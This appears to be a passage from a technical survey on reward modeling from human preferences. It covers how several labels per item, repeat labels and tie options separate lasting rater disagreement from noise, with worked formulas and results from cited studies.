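Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested distributional preference learning on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. Each response was a number between 0 and 1. The score was the number itself if it was below 0.8. Otherwise, a hidden coin flip set the score to either twice the number or zero. The models correctly predicted high variances for responses above 0.8.

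The test conditions were favorable because the models could learn from comparisons across the whole range of responses. The independence assumption also held for most pairs. The coin flip affects both scores only when both responses are at or above 0.8, which happens in 4% of pairs if the pairs are uniformly random. In all other pairs, at least one score is constant, so the two are independent.

The second experiment used HH-RLHF, which has separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Most of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behavior, so the prompts revealed which instructions applied. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instructions. When GPT-3.5 followed the same instructions as the human raters, it agreed with them 63% of the time.

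To summarize the models' output, the researchers used explained variance, or r²:

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within a response).

The first quantity measures how much responses differ from each other, and the second measures how much the scores for a single response vary. An r² of 1 would mean that the scores for any given response do not vary. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves r² unchanged, so it avoids the problem of the overall scale.

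| Training labels | r², mean-and-variance version | r², categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions have their lowest r² on the combined data, so the method detected the mixed labeling instructions without data on which instruction each label followed. The absolute values are harder to interpret. For the helpfulness labels, the spread within responses makes up 11% of the total variance in one version and 37% in the other. Both versions used the same votes, so the difference must come from the models' assumptions and training.

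Detecting mixed instructions is different from measuring disagreement between raters. One perfectly consistent person could produce the same conflict by labeling a dangerous but informative answer as more helpful under one set of instructions and more harmful under the other. The r² values also come entirely from the models' own outputs, with no comparison between the variances and the spread of several people's judgments of the same response.

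The variances were still useful for resisting jailbreaks. The researchers ranked responses by the 1st percentile of each predicted distribution instead of the mean, which penalizes responses with a wide spread. They tested this on 187 pairs, each with a safe and a harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt. Using the mean, the categorical model trained on the combined labels scored the harmful answer higher in 32.1% of pairs. Using the 1st percentile cut this to 13.4% with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. For the mean-and-variance model, the rate fell from 30.5% to 20.3%, but accuracy on helpfulness also fell, from 68.4% to 66.4%.

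This use requires only that the variance be larger where the instructions conflict. Predicting how many people will dislike a response requires an accurate variance estimate, and Siththaranjan and colleagues do not establish when their method produces one. Checking the estimates requires several raters to label the same items.

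## What do several raters per item add?

In *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) explain the value of a second label with an example from medicine. A model predicts from X-ray scans whether a bone will need a cast. For one large group of scans, it predicts a 50% chance. Perhaps every scan in the group is ambiguous, and half of all doctors would recommend a cast for each. Or perhaps half of the scans clearly call for a cast and the other half clearly don't, and the model can't tell them apart.

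If each scan gets one doctor's opinion, the data are half yes and half no whether every scan is ambiguous or every scan is clear. A second independent opinion per scan distinguishes the two cases, because the doctors disagree on half of the scans if all are ambiguous and on none if all are clear.

The same test works for a group of preference pairs with a predicted vote share of 70%. Two randomly chosen raters disagree on 42% of the pairs if every pair divides people 70–30, and on none if raters are unanimous on every pair. Most real groups presumably fall somewhere between, and the rate of disagreement shows where. On a pair with vote share p, two random raters disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Let m be the average vote share in the group, V the variance of the vote share from pair to pair, and D the fraction of pairs on which two raters disagree. Averaging over the group gives

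V = m(1 − m) − D/2.

If the 70% group shows 34% disagreement, V is 0.21 − 0.17 = 0.04. This would happen, for example, if half of the pairs had a vote share of 90% and the other half 50%.

The formula also splits the uncertainty about a single vote, m(1 − m), into two parts. D/2 comes from raters who disagree about the same pair, and V comes from differences between pairs that the model treats alike.

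| Pairs in the 70% group | Two raters disagree | Part from divided raters | Part from differences between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 70–30 | 42% | 0.21 | 0 |
| Half 90–10, half 50–50 | 34% | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| All unanimous | 0% | 0 | 0.21 |

In Dorka's terms, uncertainty from differences between pairs is epistemic, and uncertainty from disagreement among raters is aleatoric. A model could remove the epistemic uncertainty by learning to tell the pairs apart.

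The calculation assumes the two labels are independent. Raters who see each other's answers will probably agree more often, which would make the pairs look more clear-cut than they are.

### From two labels to k

Ahdritz and colleagues call a set of k independent labels on one item a k-snapshot. Their models predict a distribution of possible vote shares for each item, such as "equally likely to be 90% or 50%". A model is higher-order calibrated if the true vote shares of the items that receive the same prediction follow the predicted distribution. Ordinary calibration requires only that the average of those true vote shares match the predicted average.

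Nobody observes true vote shares, so researchers can't check this directly. Ahdritz and colleagues therefore define a weaker condition, k-th order calibration, which they can check in four steps:

1. Group the items that receive the same prediction.
2. Collect k labels for each item.
3. Count how many items received 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k votes for A.
4. Compare these counts with the ones that the predicted distribution implies.

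If a model predicts that 90% of raters prefer A on half the pairs and 50% do on the other half, then with two raters per pair, both should choose A on 53% of pairs, both should choose B on 13%, and they should split on 34%. If the observed figures are 49%, 9% and 42%, the prediction is wrong, because those are the figures expected when raters divide 70–30 on every pair. An ordinary calibration check would not detect the error, since 70% of the individual labels favor A in both cases.

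More labels per item reveal more about the distribution of vote shares. If a pair has vote share p for A, the probability that k random raters all choose A is p^k. The fraction of pairs on which all k raters choose A therefore estimates the average of p^k, which is the k-th moment of the distribution. Smaller subsets of the k raters give the lower moments. The first moment is the mean, and the first two together give the variance.

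With k labels per item, we can identify the first k moments of p across the pairs, but not its full distribution. The probability of any particular count, such as three votes out of four, is a polynomial in p of degree k, so its average over the pairs depends only on those moments.

Two labels per item are enough to estimate average disagreement, measured as p(1 − p), because this formula contains no power of p above the square and its average depends only on the first two moments. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that second-order calibration is enough to estimate the Brier entropy, 4p(1 − p), which is the same measure scaled to equal 1 at an even split. The more familiar Shannon entropy, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), is not a polynomial, and estimating it closely takes more labels per item. When both entropies are scaled to equal 1 at an even split, they never differ by more than 0.15, and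 Ahdritz and colleagues recommend the Brier version for most practical work.

One way to train a model for this is to treat every possible k-snapshot as a category to predict. The other starts with an ordinary model trained on single labels. The researcher groups items by the model's predictions, collects k labels for a sample of items in each group, and replaces the group's single prediction with the sampled items' vote fractions. Only the sampled items need several raters. By the paper's bound, about 1,000 pairs with two labels each are enough to estimate the distribution of two-label results in one group to within 5 percentage points of vote share, with 95% confidence.

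*Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a test for models of this kind that needs only one label per item. It checks whether, among items with the same predicted distribution, the fraction of positive labels equals the distribution's mean. If 70% of labels favor A, a model that predicts "all 70–30" would pass, and so would a model that predicts "all unanimous, 70% of them for A". Hoarau proves that if a model meets this condition, its predicted spread adds no information about the label beyond the mean. The test can reveal wrong averages, but checking the predicted variation between items requires a second label.

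### Predicting pairs of labels

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train a model to predict two labels for the same item, giving it the first label before it predicts the second. They compare this to a student peeking at someone else's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know it. If the model correctly predicts that a pair divides people 70–30, seeing one rater's choice doesn't improve its prediction of the next rater's. If it can predict that raters will be unanimous but not whether they will choose A or B, seeing the first choice lets it predict the second with certainty.

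The amount by which the first label changes the second prediction gives the variance of the vote share:

V = P(both choose A) − P(first chooses A) × P(second chooses A).

This is the covariance of the two labels, counting A as 1 and B as 0. Johnson and colleagues also write it in a form that is easier to compute:

V = P(A) × [P(second chooses A, given that the first did) − P(A)].

In the group where half the pairs are 90–10 and half are 50–50, P(A) is 0.7. A first vote for A makes it more likely that the pair is 90–10, which raises the predicted probability that the second vote is also for A to about 0.757. V is then 0.7 × 0.057 = 0.04, the same value as before. If all the pairs are 70–30, the probability stays at 0.7 and V is 0. If all the pairs are unanimous, the probability rises to 1 and V is 0.21.

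Johnson and colleagues prove that if the predictions for pairs of labels are calibrated, V equals the true variance of the vote share among items that the model doesn't distinguish. So V measures the model's uncertainty about an item's vote share, and subtracting V from the variance of a single vote, P(A)(1 − P(A)), gives the estimated disagreement between raters. A small V also limits the error in the predicted vote share. If V is 0.0005, the true vote share is within 10 percentage points of the prediction for at least 95% of such items.

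These guarantees depend on calibration, which a trained model may not achieve. But paired labels also let us measure the error of a badly calibrated model. We code each item's two labels as 1 or 0, subtract the predicted vote share from each, and multiply the two differences. Because the labels are independent, the average of this product across items equals the average squared error of the predicted vote share, even though the true share is unknown.

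For a prediction of 0.7, the product of the two raters' deviations from it is 0.09 if both choose A, 0.49 if both choose B, and −0.21 if they split. If raters favor A 70–30 on every pair, these products average zero, because the prediction is exactly right. If raters are unanimous on every pair, with 70% of pairs going to A, the products average 0.21. Johnson and colleagues use such products from held-out items to widen or narrow a model's error bars, with a guarantee that requires no assumption about how people vote and is impossible with one label per item.

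### Tests on images

Both groups of researchers tested their methods on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs that raters sorted into ten categories, such as truck, deer and airplane. At least 50 raters labeled each image, so the proportions of their answers approximate the true proportions well.

Johnson and colleagues first trained their networks on a related set with three labels per image, then used half of CIFAR-10H for further training and the other half for testing. During training, the pair-prediction networks received two random labels for an image together, while the competing methods received the same two labels as separate examples. Each method also predicted its own squared error, which the researchers compared with the actual squared error. They repeated the experiment with extra categories and scrambled image centers, which made the images harder to classify.

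| Method | Predicted error | Actual error | Predicted error, harder task | Actual error, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separately trained networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Epinet, which adds random inputs | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Pair prediction, standard network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction, SNGP network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

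SNGP is a network whose output layer is based on a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model. The method with eight networks estimates its error from how much they disagree. That estimate stayed at 0.014 on the harder task, although the actual error nearly tripled. The networks presumably made similar mistakes, so their disagreement didn't grow with the error.

Averages can match even if the estimates for individual images are poor, so the researchers also compared predicted and actual errors within groups of images with similar predictions. The SNGP version of pair prediction had an average mismatch of 0.009 on the original task, compared with 0.039 for the best method that didn't use pairs. On the harder task, the figures were 0.011 and 0.089. Pair prediction did not reduce accuracy. However, the networks sometimes overfitted the small dataset and output negative variances, so the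 researchers added a penalty to discourage this.

Ahdritz and colleagues took a network trained on one label per image and adjusted it with k-snapshots from half of CIFAR-10H. They sorted the images into 100 groups by the most likely category and the network's confidence in it. On the other half, they measured the error in the predicted disagreement, with disagreement expressed as Shannon entropy. They ran a similar test on FER+, a set of about 36,000 photographs of faces in which ten raters per image named the emotion.

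| Labels per image | Error on CIFAR-10H | Error on FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.501 | 0.615 |
| 2 | 0.307 | 0.349 |
| 3 | – | 0.217 |
| 4 | – | 0.139 |
| 5 | 0.158 | – |
| 10 | 0.088 | 0.041 |
| 50 | 0.026 | – |

With one label per face on FER+, the error was about as large as the disagreement, which had an average entropy of 0.6. Two labels per item helped, but on CIFAR-10H they did no better than an ensemble of eight networks trained on single labels, which had an error of 0.308. The large gains came with five or more labels per item.

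The experiment measured Shannon entropy, so it doesn't contradict the proof that two labels are enough for Brier entropy. Small samples also understate disagreement. When a binary item divides people evenly, two raters agree half the time, and their labels then show no disagreement. Some of the improvement with more labels presumably comes from reducing this bias. For p(1 − p), multiplying the value calculated from k labels by k/(k − 1) corrects the bias exactly. With two raters, this doubles the value.

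The lowest errors in the table probably understate the true error somewhat, because the researchers treated the 50 or 10 available labels as the truth. A model adjusted with all ten FER+ labels is tested against labels with the same kind of sampling noise.

On FER+, Ahdritz and colleagues also tried training a network on the snapshots directly. With four labels per face, its error was 0.355, compared with 0.139 for the adjustment after training, although the two methods grouped the images differently. One disadvantage of direct training is that a snapshot of four labels from ten categories can have 715 different tallies, so most of them will be rare in the data. Four comparisons of the same two responses have only five possible tallies, which should make direct training easier on preference data. Image experiments can't show whether reward models trained on several raters' preferences predict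 disagreement well.

The adjusted network also separated two kinds of difficult images. Those with mostly epistemic uncertainty tended to show objects from unusual angles or in close crops, though people recognized the objects easily. Those with mostly aleatoric uncertainty were usually blurry or ambiguous, but a few looked clear and still divided raters, such as a photo of a cat in someone's arms.

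### Recovering the distribution of vote shares

A researcher may want to know how often people are divided across a whole dataset, without needing to know which pairs divide them. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) study the general form of this problem in *Learning Populations of Parameters*. They consider many coins, each with its own unknown probability of heads and each flipped t times. In a preference dataset, each coin is a pair, each flip is one rater's choice, and the probability of heads is the vote share.

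Plotting the fraction of votes for A on each pair makes the underlying vote shares look more varied than they are. If every pair had an underlying vote share of exactly 50%, four raters per pair would still produce fractions from 0 to 1. More pairs would not help, because each fraction would still come from only four votes.

Tian and colleagues use the moments instead. To estimate the second moment, they calculate the fraction of rater pairs on each item in which both raters chose A. If three of four raters chose A, then both raters chose A in three of the six pairs, so the fraction is 0.5. They average this fraction over all items, do the same for each moment up to t, and then search numerically for a distribution of vote shares that has those moments.

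They measure error by the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance that the vote shares in one distribution would have to move to match the other. With enough items, their method's error is at most of order 1/t, where t is the number of raters per item. The simple method's error is of order 1/√t, so halving it takes four times as many raters per item instead of twice as many.

To have "enough items", the number of items, N, must grow exponentially with the number of raters per item, t, because the full bound is π/t plus a term that falls as 1/√N but grows exponentially with t. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) studies maximum likelihood, which chooses the distribution that makes the observed counts most probable. Its error is also of order 1/t as long as t is at most of order log N. Beyond that, the higher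 moments are too noisy for Tian and colleagues' method, but maximum likelihood still works over a wide range of t, with an error of order 1/√(t log N). Both rates are the best possible, up to a constant factor.

The constants matter when there are few raters. With four raters per item, the bound π/t is 0.79, which guarantees very little because two distributions of vote shares can be at most 1 apart. Tian and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee an average error below 1/(4t), or about 0.06 for four raters. The theory therefore shows how the error falls as raters are added, but with four raters the best possible guarantee could be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.79.

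Their tests on real data are encouraging. For 25,156 airline flights with at least 50 records each, they used only six or ten records per flight to estimate how the probability of delay varied across flights. The estimate closely matched the distribution from the full records. They also examined whether the chance of a male varied between about 8,000 litters of puppies. The probability of a male averaged 0.497 and its square averaged 0.249. These averages imply almost no variation, so the data were consistent with an even chance in every litter. In a preference dataset with similar figures, nearly every pair would divide raters evenly.

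### What four raters can show

Four raters per pair are enough to clearly distinguish some populations of pairs. If every pair has a vote share of 50%, all four raters will agree on about 12.5% of pairs (2 × 0.5⁴). If half of the pairs have a vote share of 10% and half have 90%, all four will agree on about 66% (0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴). The average vote is 50% in both cases, so one label per pair would show no difference.

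| True vote shares | All four agree | Three against one | Two against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 12.5% | 50.0% | 37.5% |
| Half 10%, half 90% | 65.6% | 29.5% | 4.9% |
| Half 30%, half 70% | 24.8% | 48.7% | 26.5% |
| Three quarters 50%, one eighth 10%, one eighth 90% | 25.8% | 44.9% | 29.3% |

A sample of 100 pairs would easily separate the first two rows. The last two are much harder to separate. In one, every pair has a moderate majority, while in the other, most pairs divide people evenly and a few have a strong majority. Both have an average of 50% and a variance of 0.04, and their third moments also match because both are symmetrical, so no amount of data with three raters per pair could distinguish them. A fourth rater makes it possible, but the largest difference between the rows is only about 4 percentage points. In a sample of 1,000 pairs, the random error in each figure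 is up to about 1.6 points.

Comparison data can always be made symmetrical by choosing at random which response in each pair is called A, since the labels are arbitrary. A vote share for A of 30% is then as likely as one of 70%. The third moment therefore follows from the first two, so a third rater improves the estimate of the variance but adds no new information about the shape of the distribution.

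Four raters reveal much less about any one pair. With n raters, the standard error of an estimated vote share (the typical size of its random error) is √(p(1 − p)/n).

| Raters | Standard error at a 50–50 split | Standard error at a 90–10 split |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

A developer who tries to remove controversial pairs by keeping only those on which all four raters agree will therefore still keep one in eight of the pairs on which people are evenly divided. More raters per pair would reduce the problem, but the same budget would then cover fewer pairs. In *Judging with Confidence* (2025), the same budget paid for either 5,000 prompts with ten labels each or 50,000 prompts with one.

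Information from other items can make up for some of the missing raters. Tian and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads twice. Judged by those two flips alone, it appears to land heads every time. But if flips of thousands of other coins show that nearly all are fair, this one is probably fair too.

*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models that evaluate responses. It counts the model's prediction as a number of human labels, based on how trustworthy the prediction is, and adds the real labels to them. If a prediction of 70% for A counts as six labels and four real raters all choose B, the estimate for A is 4.2 out of 10, or 42%, compared with 0% from the four votes alone. More labels reduce the uncertainty about what the pool of raters thinks, but not the disagreement within the pool.

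### What different raters leave mixed together

Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous votes can't separate lasting disagreement from momentary noise, and adding raters doesn't change that. Two different raters disagree 42% of the time in each of the wavering, split and guessing populations.

The methods of Ahdritz et al. and Johnson et al. therefore count the two together as aleatoric uncertainty. Measuring how much of the 42% is noise requires a second label from the same rater.

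## How is lasting disagreement separated from a rater's inconsistency?

In a repeat-label design, a rater compares the same two responses twice, some time apart, without seeing their first answer. The dataset must record that both labels came from one person but needs no other information about that person. Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting ordinary anonymous labels for most of a dataset and repeat labels for a smaller part.

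Momentary noise causes one rater to give different answers to the same question, but two raters may also differ because of a lasting difference between them. Lasting disagreement is therefore present if two raters disagree with each other more often than one rater disagrees with their own earlier answers.

### The covariance identity

Saravanan and colleagues turn this comparison into an exact formula. As before, labels are +1 for A and −1 for B. The average of the raters' leanings is μ, and the variance of those leanings is τ, the lasting disagreement.

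1. Assume that a rater's two labels are independent draws with the same leaning. The average product of the two labels is then the leaning squared.
2. Averaged over all raters, the product equals the average squared leaning.
3. Since τ is the average squared leaning minus μ²,

τ = (average product of a rater's two labels) − μ².

The right-hand side is the covariance of the two labels. The product is 1 when two labels match and −1 when they differ, so its average is 1 minus twice the rate of disagreement. For two different raters, the average product is μ². Substituting both facts into the formula gives a more readable version:

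τ/2 = (rate at which two raters disagree) − (rate at which one rater disagrees with themselves).

On a pair with a 70–30 vote, two raters disagree 42% of the time. If individual raters also contradict themselves 42% of the time, τ is 0 and all the disagreement is noise. If they contradict themselves only 12% of the time, τ is 2 × (0.42 − 0.12) = 0.60, out of a maximum of 0.84.

### How many repeats it takes

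Suppose 100 raters label a pair once and 70 choose A, while 50 other raters label it twice and 44 of them give the same answer both times. With A coded as +1 and B as −1, the average label is 0.4, and the average product of a rater's two labels is (44 − 6)/50 = 0.76. The estimate of τ is 0.76 − 0.4² = 0.60.

This estimate is slightly too low on average, because the square of a noisy average tends to exceed the square of the true average. The bias is exactly (1 − μ²)/n, where n is the number of single labels. For a 70–30 vote, it is 0.084 with ten labels and 0.0084 with 100. Replacing the squared average, m², with (nm² − 1)/(n − 1) removes the bias.

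Random error is a bigger problem. Under the paper's general bound, which covers the worst case, estimating τ to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 3,500 raters who label the pair twice and 14,000 single labels. The paper's exact variance formula implies that, with plenty of single labels, about 160 raters labeling twice would be enough in the example, or about 370 if all raters were wavering. That is still far more than anyone is likely to collect for one pair.

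Estimating average lasting disagreement over many pairs takes far fewer labels per pair than estimating it for a single pair. The simple formula still works with averaged rates because it depends only on the difference between them. Suppose 1,000 pairs each get two labels from one rater and one from another, and the two raters disagree 42% of the time while the first rater contradicts their own earlier label 12% of the time. The average lasting disagreement is then 0.60, with a standard error of about 0.04. Both raters have to judge the same pairs, because otherwise differences between pairs would be counted as differences between people.

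### Why raters also need a way to declare a tie

Repeat labels cannot show how many raters have no preference. Each of these populations produces a 70–30 vote in which 12% of raters switch on a second showing:

- 73% of raters lean toward A and 27% toward B, and everyone picks their favorite about 94% of the time.
- 58% always choose A, 18% always choose B, and 24% have no preference and guess.

The two populations have the same τ of 0.60, but the share of hidden ties, α, is 0 in one and 24% in the other. Adding an "about the same" option to the form distinguishes them. The proportion of raters who choose it is α, and the proportion choosing A minus the proportion choosing B is μ. Raters without a preference no longer have to choose A or B, so a habit of clicking the first option no longer distorts μ.

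Each rater still needs to judge the same comparison more than once, even when ties are allowed. If 58% of labels favor A, 24% are ties and 18% favor B, the raters may have firm but different opinions, or each rater may give all three answers in those proportions.

| Labels collected | Average preference (μ) | Lasting disagreement (τ) | Share of ties (α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous forced choices | Yes | No | No |
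| Forced choices with repeats | Yes | Yes | No |
| Choices with a tie option | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both additions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Saravanan and colleagues also tried these richer labels in their simulation of averaging, personalizing and asking again, where each action was right for a third of the pairs. The decision rule asked again if estimated ties exceeded 15%, and otherwise personalized if estimated τ exceeded 0.15. With repeats but no tie option, the rule found the pairs that called for personalizing but averaged those that called for asking again. With a tie option but no repeats, it found the pairs that called for asking again but could not tell those that called for averaging from those that called for personalizing. Each version could be right on at most two thirds of the pairs, and only the combination reliably recovered all three actions. The simulated raters followed the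 assumptions of the proofs, so the test is only weak evidence about real raters.

A single tie button also combines two different reactions. A rater may find two recipes equally good, or may be unable to rank a kind answer against a blunt but more accurate one. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't compare" would show how common each reaction is. Repeating the question with a tie option would show whether the same people choose a tie each time, and whether they favor A or B when they do pick one.

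People declare ties when they have the option. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 148 of the 821 retained judgments (18%) were ties.

### When repeat labels mislead

The formula assumes that only the rater's leaning connects the two labels. A rater who remembers the first answer may repeat it, which breaks this assumption. Suppose every rater has a 70% chance of preferring the same response in a pair, but half of them remember their first answer and repeat it. The rate of self-contradiction falls from 42% to 21%, and the estimate of τ rises to 0.42, although its true value is 0.

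Changes of opinion have the opposite effect and lower the estimate. If a split population has a true τ of 0.84 and 10% of raters change sides between the two showings, in equal numbers each way, the estimate drops to 0.64. Whether this is an error depends on how long a difference must persist to count as lasting.

Raters who label the same item twice within a short interval are more likely to repeat their first label from memory, while a longer interval gives their opinions more time to change. Labels from a single session are also affected by the same mood and tiredness. A researcher could vary the interval and see how much the estimate of inconsistency changes.

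Clicking habits can look like opinions too. If some indifferent raters always click the left response and others always click the right, each group will look consistent as long as the responses stay in the same positions. Swapping the positions the second time raters see the pair exposes the habit.

Even a correct estimate of τ does not explain why raters differ. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both could be perfectly consistent, and the remedy would be clearer instructions, not a personalized chatbot. Detecting this problem takes methods other than consistency checks, such as interviewing raters about how they read the criteria.

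### How often raters contradict themselves

In the three-day repeat from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants preferred the same chatbot response in 68% of 75 cases. The rate rose to 74% when the original preference was strong. The researchers considered slight preferences too unreliable, so they tested their reward model only on strong ones.

Although 68% of raters preferred the same response the second time, the other 32% did not necessarily switch sides, because the form let them answer "about the same." If all 24 mismatches were ties, and those raters would have chosen at random when forced to pick, the expected rate of switching would have been only 16%. The study also can't be used to estimate τ, because participants judged responses to their own questions and no two people saw the same pair.

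Raters label more consistently when the task is more clear-cut. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), one person sorted news articles by topic twice and agreed with their own earlier labels at about 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the same scale, 68% agreement on a two-way choice is about 0.36 if both options are equally common.

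Some researchers use repeats to check the quality of raters' work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) calls this self-consistency monitoring and compares it with checking raters against experts. In its analysis, self-consistency is the better check over a wide range of sample sizes, especially when the average vote is near 50–50. An expert's label is presumably a poor standard on pairs where experts would differ. The analysis assumes that committed raters contradict themselves only rarely. The three-day repeat gives reason to doubt that assumption for close pairs, where a careful rater who wavers would look careless.

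### Labels with no opinion behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that part of this inconsistency comes from people who had no opinion to report. They looked for inconsistent scores in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, raters scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They counted a rater's scores for two very similar items as inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart.

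| Dataset | Inconsistent cases | Rate for the median rater |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 136 of 683 (20%) | 56% |
| PluriHarms | 240 of 673 (36%) | 37% |

The PluriHarms figure overstates noise, because four of the seven prompt pairs differed in meaning and deserved different scores. On the three pairs that differed only in wording, a rater's two scores were more than 15 points apart in 29% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request that was worded differently.

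PRISM also contains exact repeats, in which a rater scored an identical exchange more than once. The researchers examined 44 cases in which those scores differed by at least 15 points. Because they selected the cases for inconsistency, the sample can't be used to estimate how common it is. They classified 25 as "non-attitudes", meaning answers with no opinion behind them. For example, one rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. Another 14 were "constructed preferences", which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. One rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps seeing it as balanced one time and evasive the next.

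A constructed preference still carries some information, while a non-attitude, such as a score for a greeting, may carry none. If a rater chooses A in 75% of contexts, the researchers treat that as a weak preference and accept that training on it can be reasonable. However, they separated the two categories largely by content, asking whether an exchange gave people anything to have a preference about. Their finding that inconsistent scores for generic content were all non-attitudes is therefore almost true by definition.

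The best-known result, the reversal of 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm, comes from PluriHarms. The less consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. Removing the most inconsistent raters therefore raises the average harm score.

The new verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate. A rater who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could produce some of the correlation. Inconsistent raters may also hold milder views, and removing them would remove those views. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not easily screen for it in advance.

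### Linking one rater's labels on different items

Labels from the same person can help even if that person never sees an item twice. Shirali and colleagues train a model on examples that each contain two comparisons by one person, possibly about different prompts. The model learns to predict how likely the person is to make a given choice in both comparisons. If people who prefer the shorter answer about taxes also tend to prefer the shorter answer about gardening, the two choices will occur together more often than by chance.

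The researchers then give the model the same pair twice. Let J₁ be the predicted probability that one person chooses A both times, and J₂ the probability that the person chooses A and then B. Their sum is the vote share, and the variance of the choice probability across raters is

J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)².

In the 70–30 example with 12% self-contradiction, J₁ is 0.64 and J₂ is 0.06. The variance of the choice probabilities is 0.64 − 0.49 = 0.15, which is τ/4. The factor of 4 is 2² because leanings run from −1 to 1, twice the 0-to-1 range of choice probabilities.

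Linking different items avoids the problem of raters remembering their earlier answers. But if the training data contain no true repeats, the model has to extrapolate from similar items to identical ones, and it would miss a lasting disagreement that appears on only one pair.

Shirali and colleagues estimate the variance of raters' score differences by dividing the variance of their choice probabilities by the squared slope of the Bradley-Terry curve at the average score difference. This approximation works best when raters differ little. In the earlier example, where half the raters choose A 99% of the time and half choose it 41% of the time, the true variance is 6.1, but the formula gives 9.1 even with the correct average difference.

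The researchers use the estimate to correct direct preference optimization, which otherwise treats a close vote as a small difference in average score. They tested the correction in a simulation with three equal groups of raters who preferred different responses arranged around a circle. Uncorrected training favored the middle group's choice, although the outer groups' preferred responses had the highest average scores. The correction shifted the chatbot toward those responses.

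### Feedback from every type of rater

The approximation is unnecessary when more is known about the raters. Suppose raters fall into a known number of equally common types, each type follows the Bradley-Terry formula, and each pair gets a label from one rater of each type. Shirali and colleagues prove that training only on the pairs where all types agree recovers the correct average score differences.

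The method works because the odds of a unanimous vote for A rather than B are the product of each type's odds of choosing A. In the same example, both types choose A with probability 0.99 × 0.41 = 0.406, and both choose B with probability 0.01 × 0.59 = 0.0059. The natural logarithm of their ratio, about 69 to 1, is 4.2. Dividing that by the number of types, two, gives 2.1, the true average difference.

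Training only on pairs where all types agree leaves 59% of the labeled pairs in this example unused, and that share grows quickly with the number of types. If every rater is equally likely to choose either response, three types agree on 25% of pairs and ten types agree on about 0.2%. Shirali and colleagues also prove that, with more than three types, any loss function that trains the chatbot directly on such labels and is guaranteed to find the right answer must ignore every pair with a disagreement.

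They tested the method on HH-RLHF prompts and responses with three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A standard reward model agreed with the true average ranking on 89.6% of test pairs, and one trained on unanimous labels agreed on 93.9%. However, they redrew the simulated labels for each pair until all three types agreed. This kept every pair in the training set, so the result does not reflect any loss of accuracy from discarding data.

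Training a separate reward model for each type of rater and averaging the scores uses all the labels. The separate models also show how the types differ, which is useful for a distributional reward model. This approach takes more computation and storage, and it requires either knowing each rater's type or having enough labels per rater to infer it.

### What rankings of three responses add

According to Saravanan and colleagues, the paper by Chidambaram and colleagues mentioned earlier shows that richer labels such as rankings can reveal hidden types of raters where two-way comparisons cannot. The "ternary preferences" in that paper's title are preferences among three responses, not two-way comparisons with an added option for ties.

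Rankings can distinguish populations that one comparison per rater can't. For example, in one population, half the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In another, all six possible orders are equally common. Every pair of responses gets a 50–50 vote in both populations, but B is never ranked first in the first population and is ranked first by a third of raters in the second.

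A rater makes all the judgments in a ranking at one time, so a passing mood can affect the whole order. Separating the effect of mood from a lasting preference requires either an assumption about how the noise behaves or a second ranking on another day. Saravanan and colleagues consider repeated labels and rankings complementary, because repeated labels show whether lasting disagreement exists and rankings can then help identify the groups behind it.

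## Do graded ratings show the spread more directly?

The variance of yes-or-no labels gives no information beyond their mean. If a share p of raters say yes, coded as 1, and the rest say no, coded as 0, the mean is p and the variance is p(1 − p), so a 70% yes vote always has a variance of 0.21. But on a scale from 1 to 5, ratings with a mean of 3 can have any variance from 0, when everyone gives a 3, to 4, when half give a 1 and half give a 5.

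This freedom helps even when each response gets only one rating. Take 1,000 responses that a reward model can't tell apart, each rated by a different person. If nearly all the ratings are 3s, neither the responses nor the raters can vary much. If half are 1s and half are 5s, the responses, the raters or both vary a lot, but the ratings don't show which. A model that learns to predict the probability of each rating will learn these proportions without assuming a bell curve.

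### Four sources of variation

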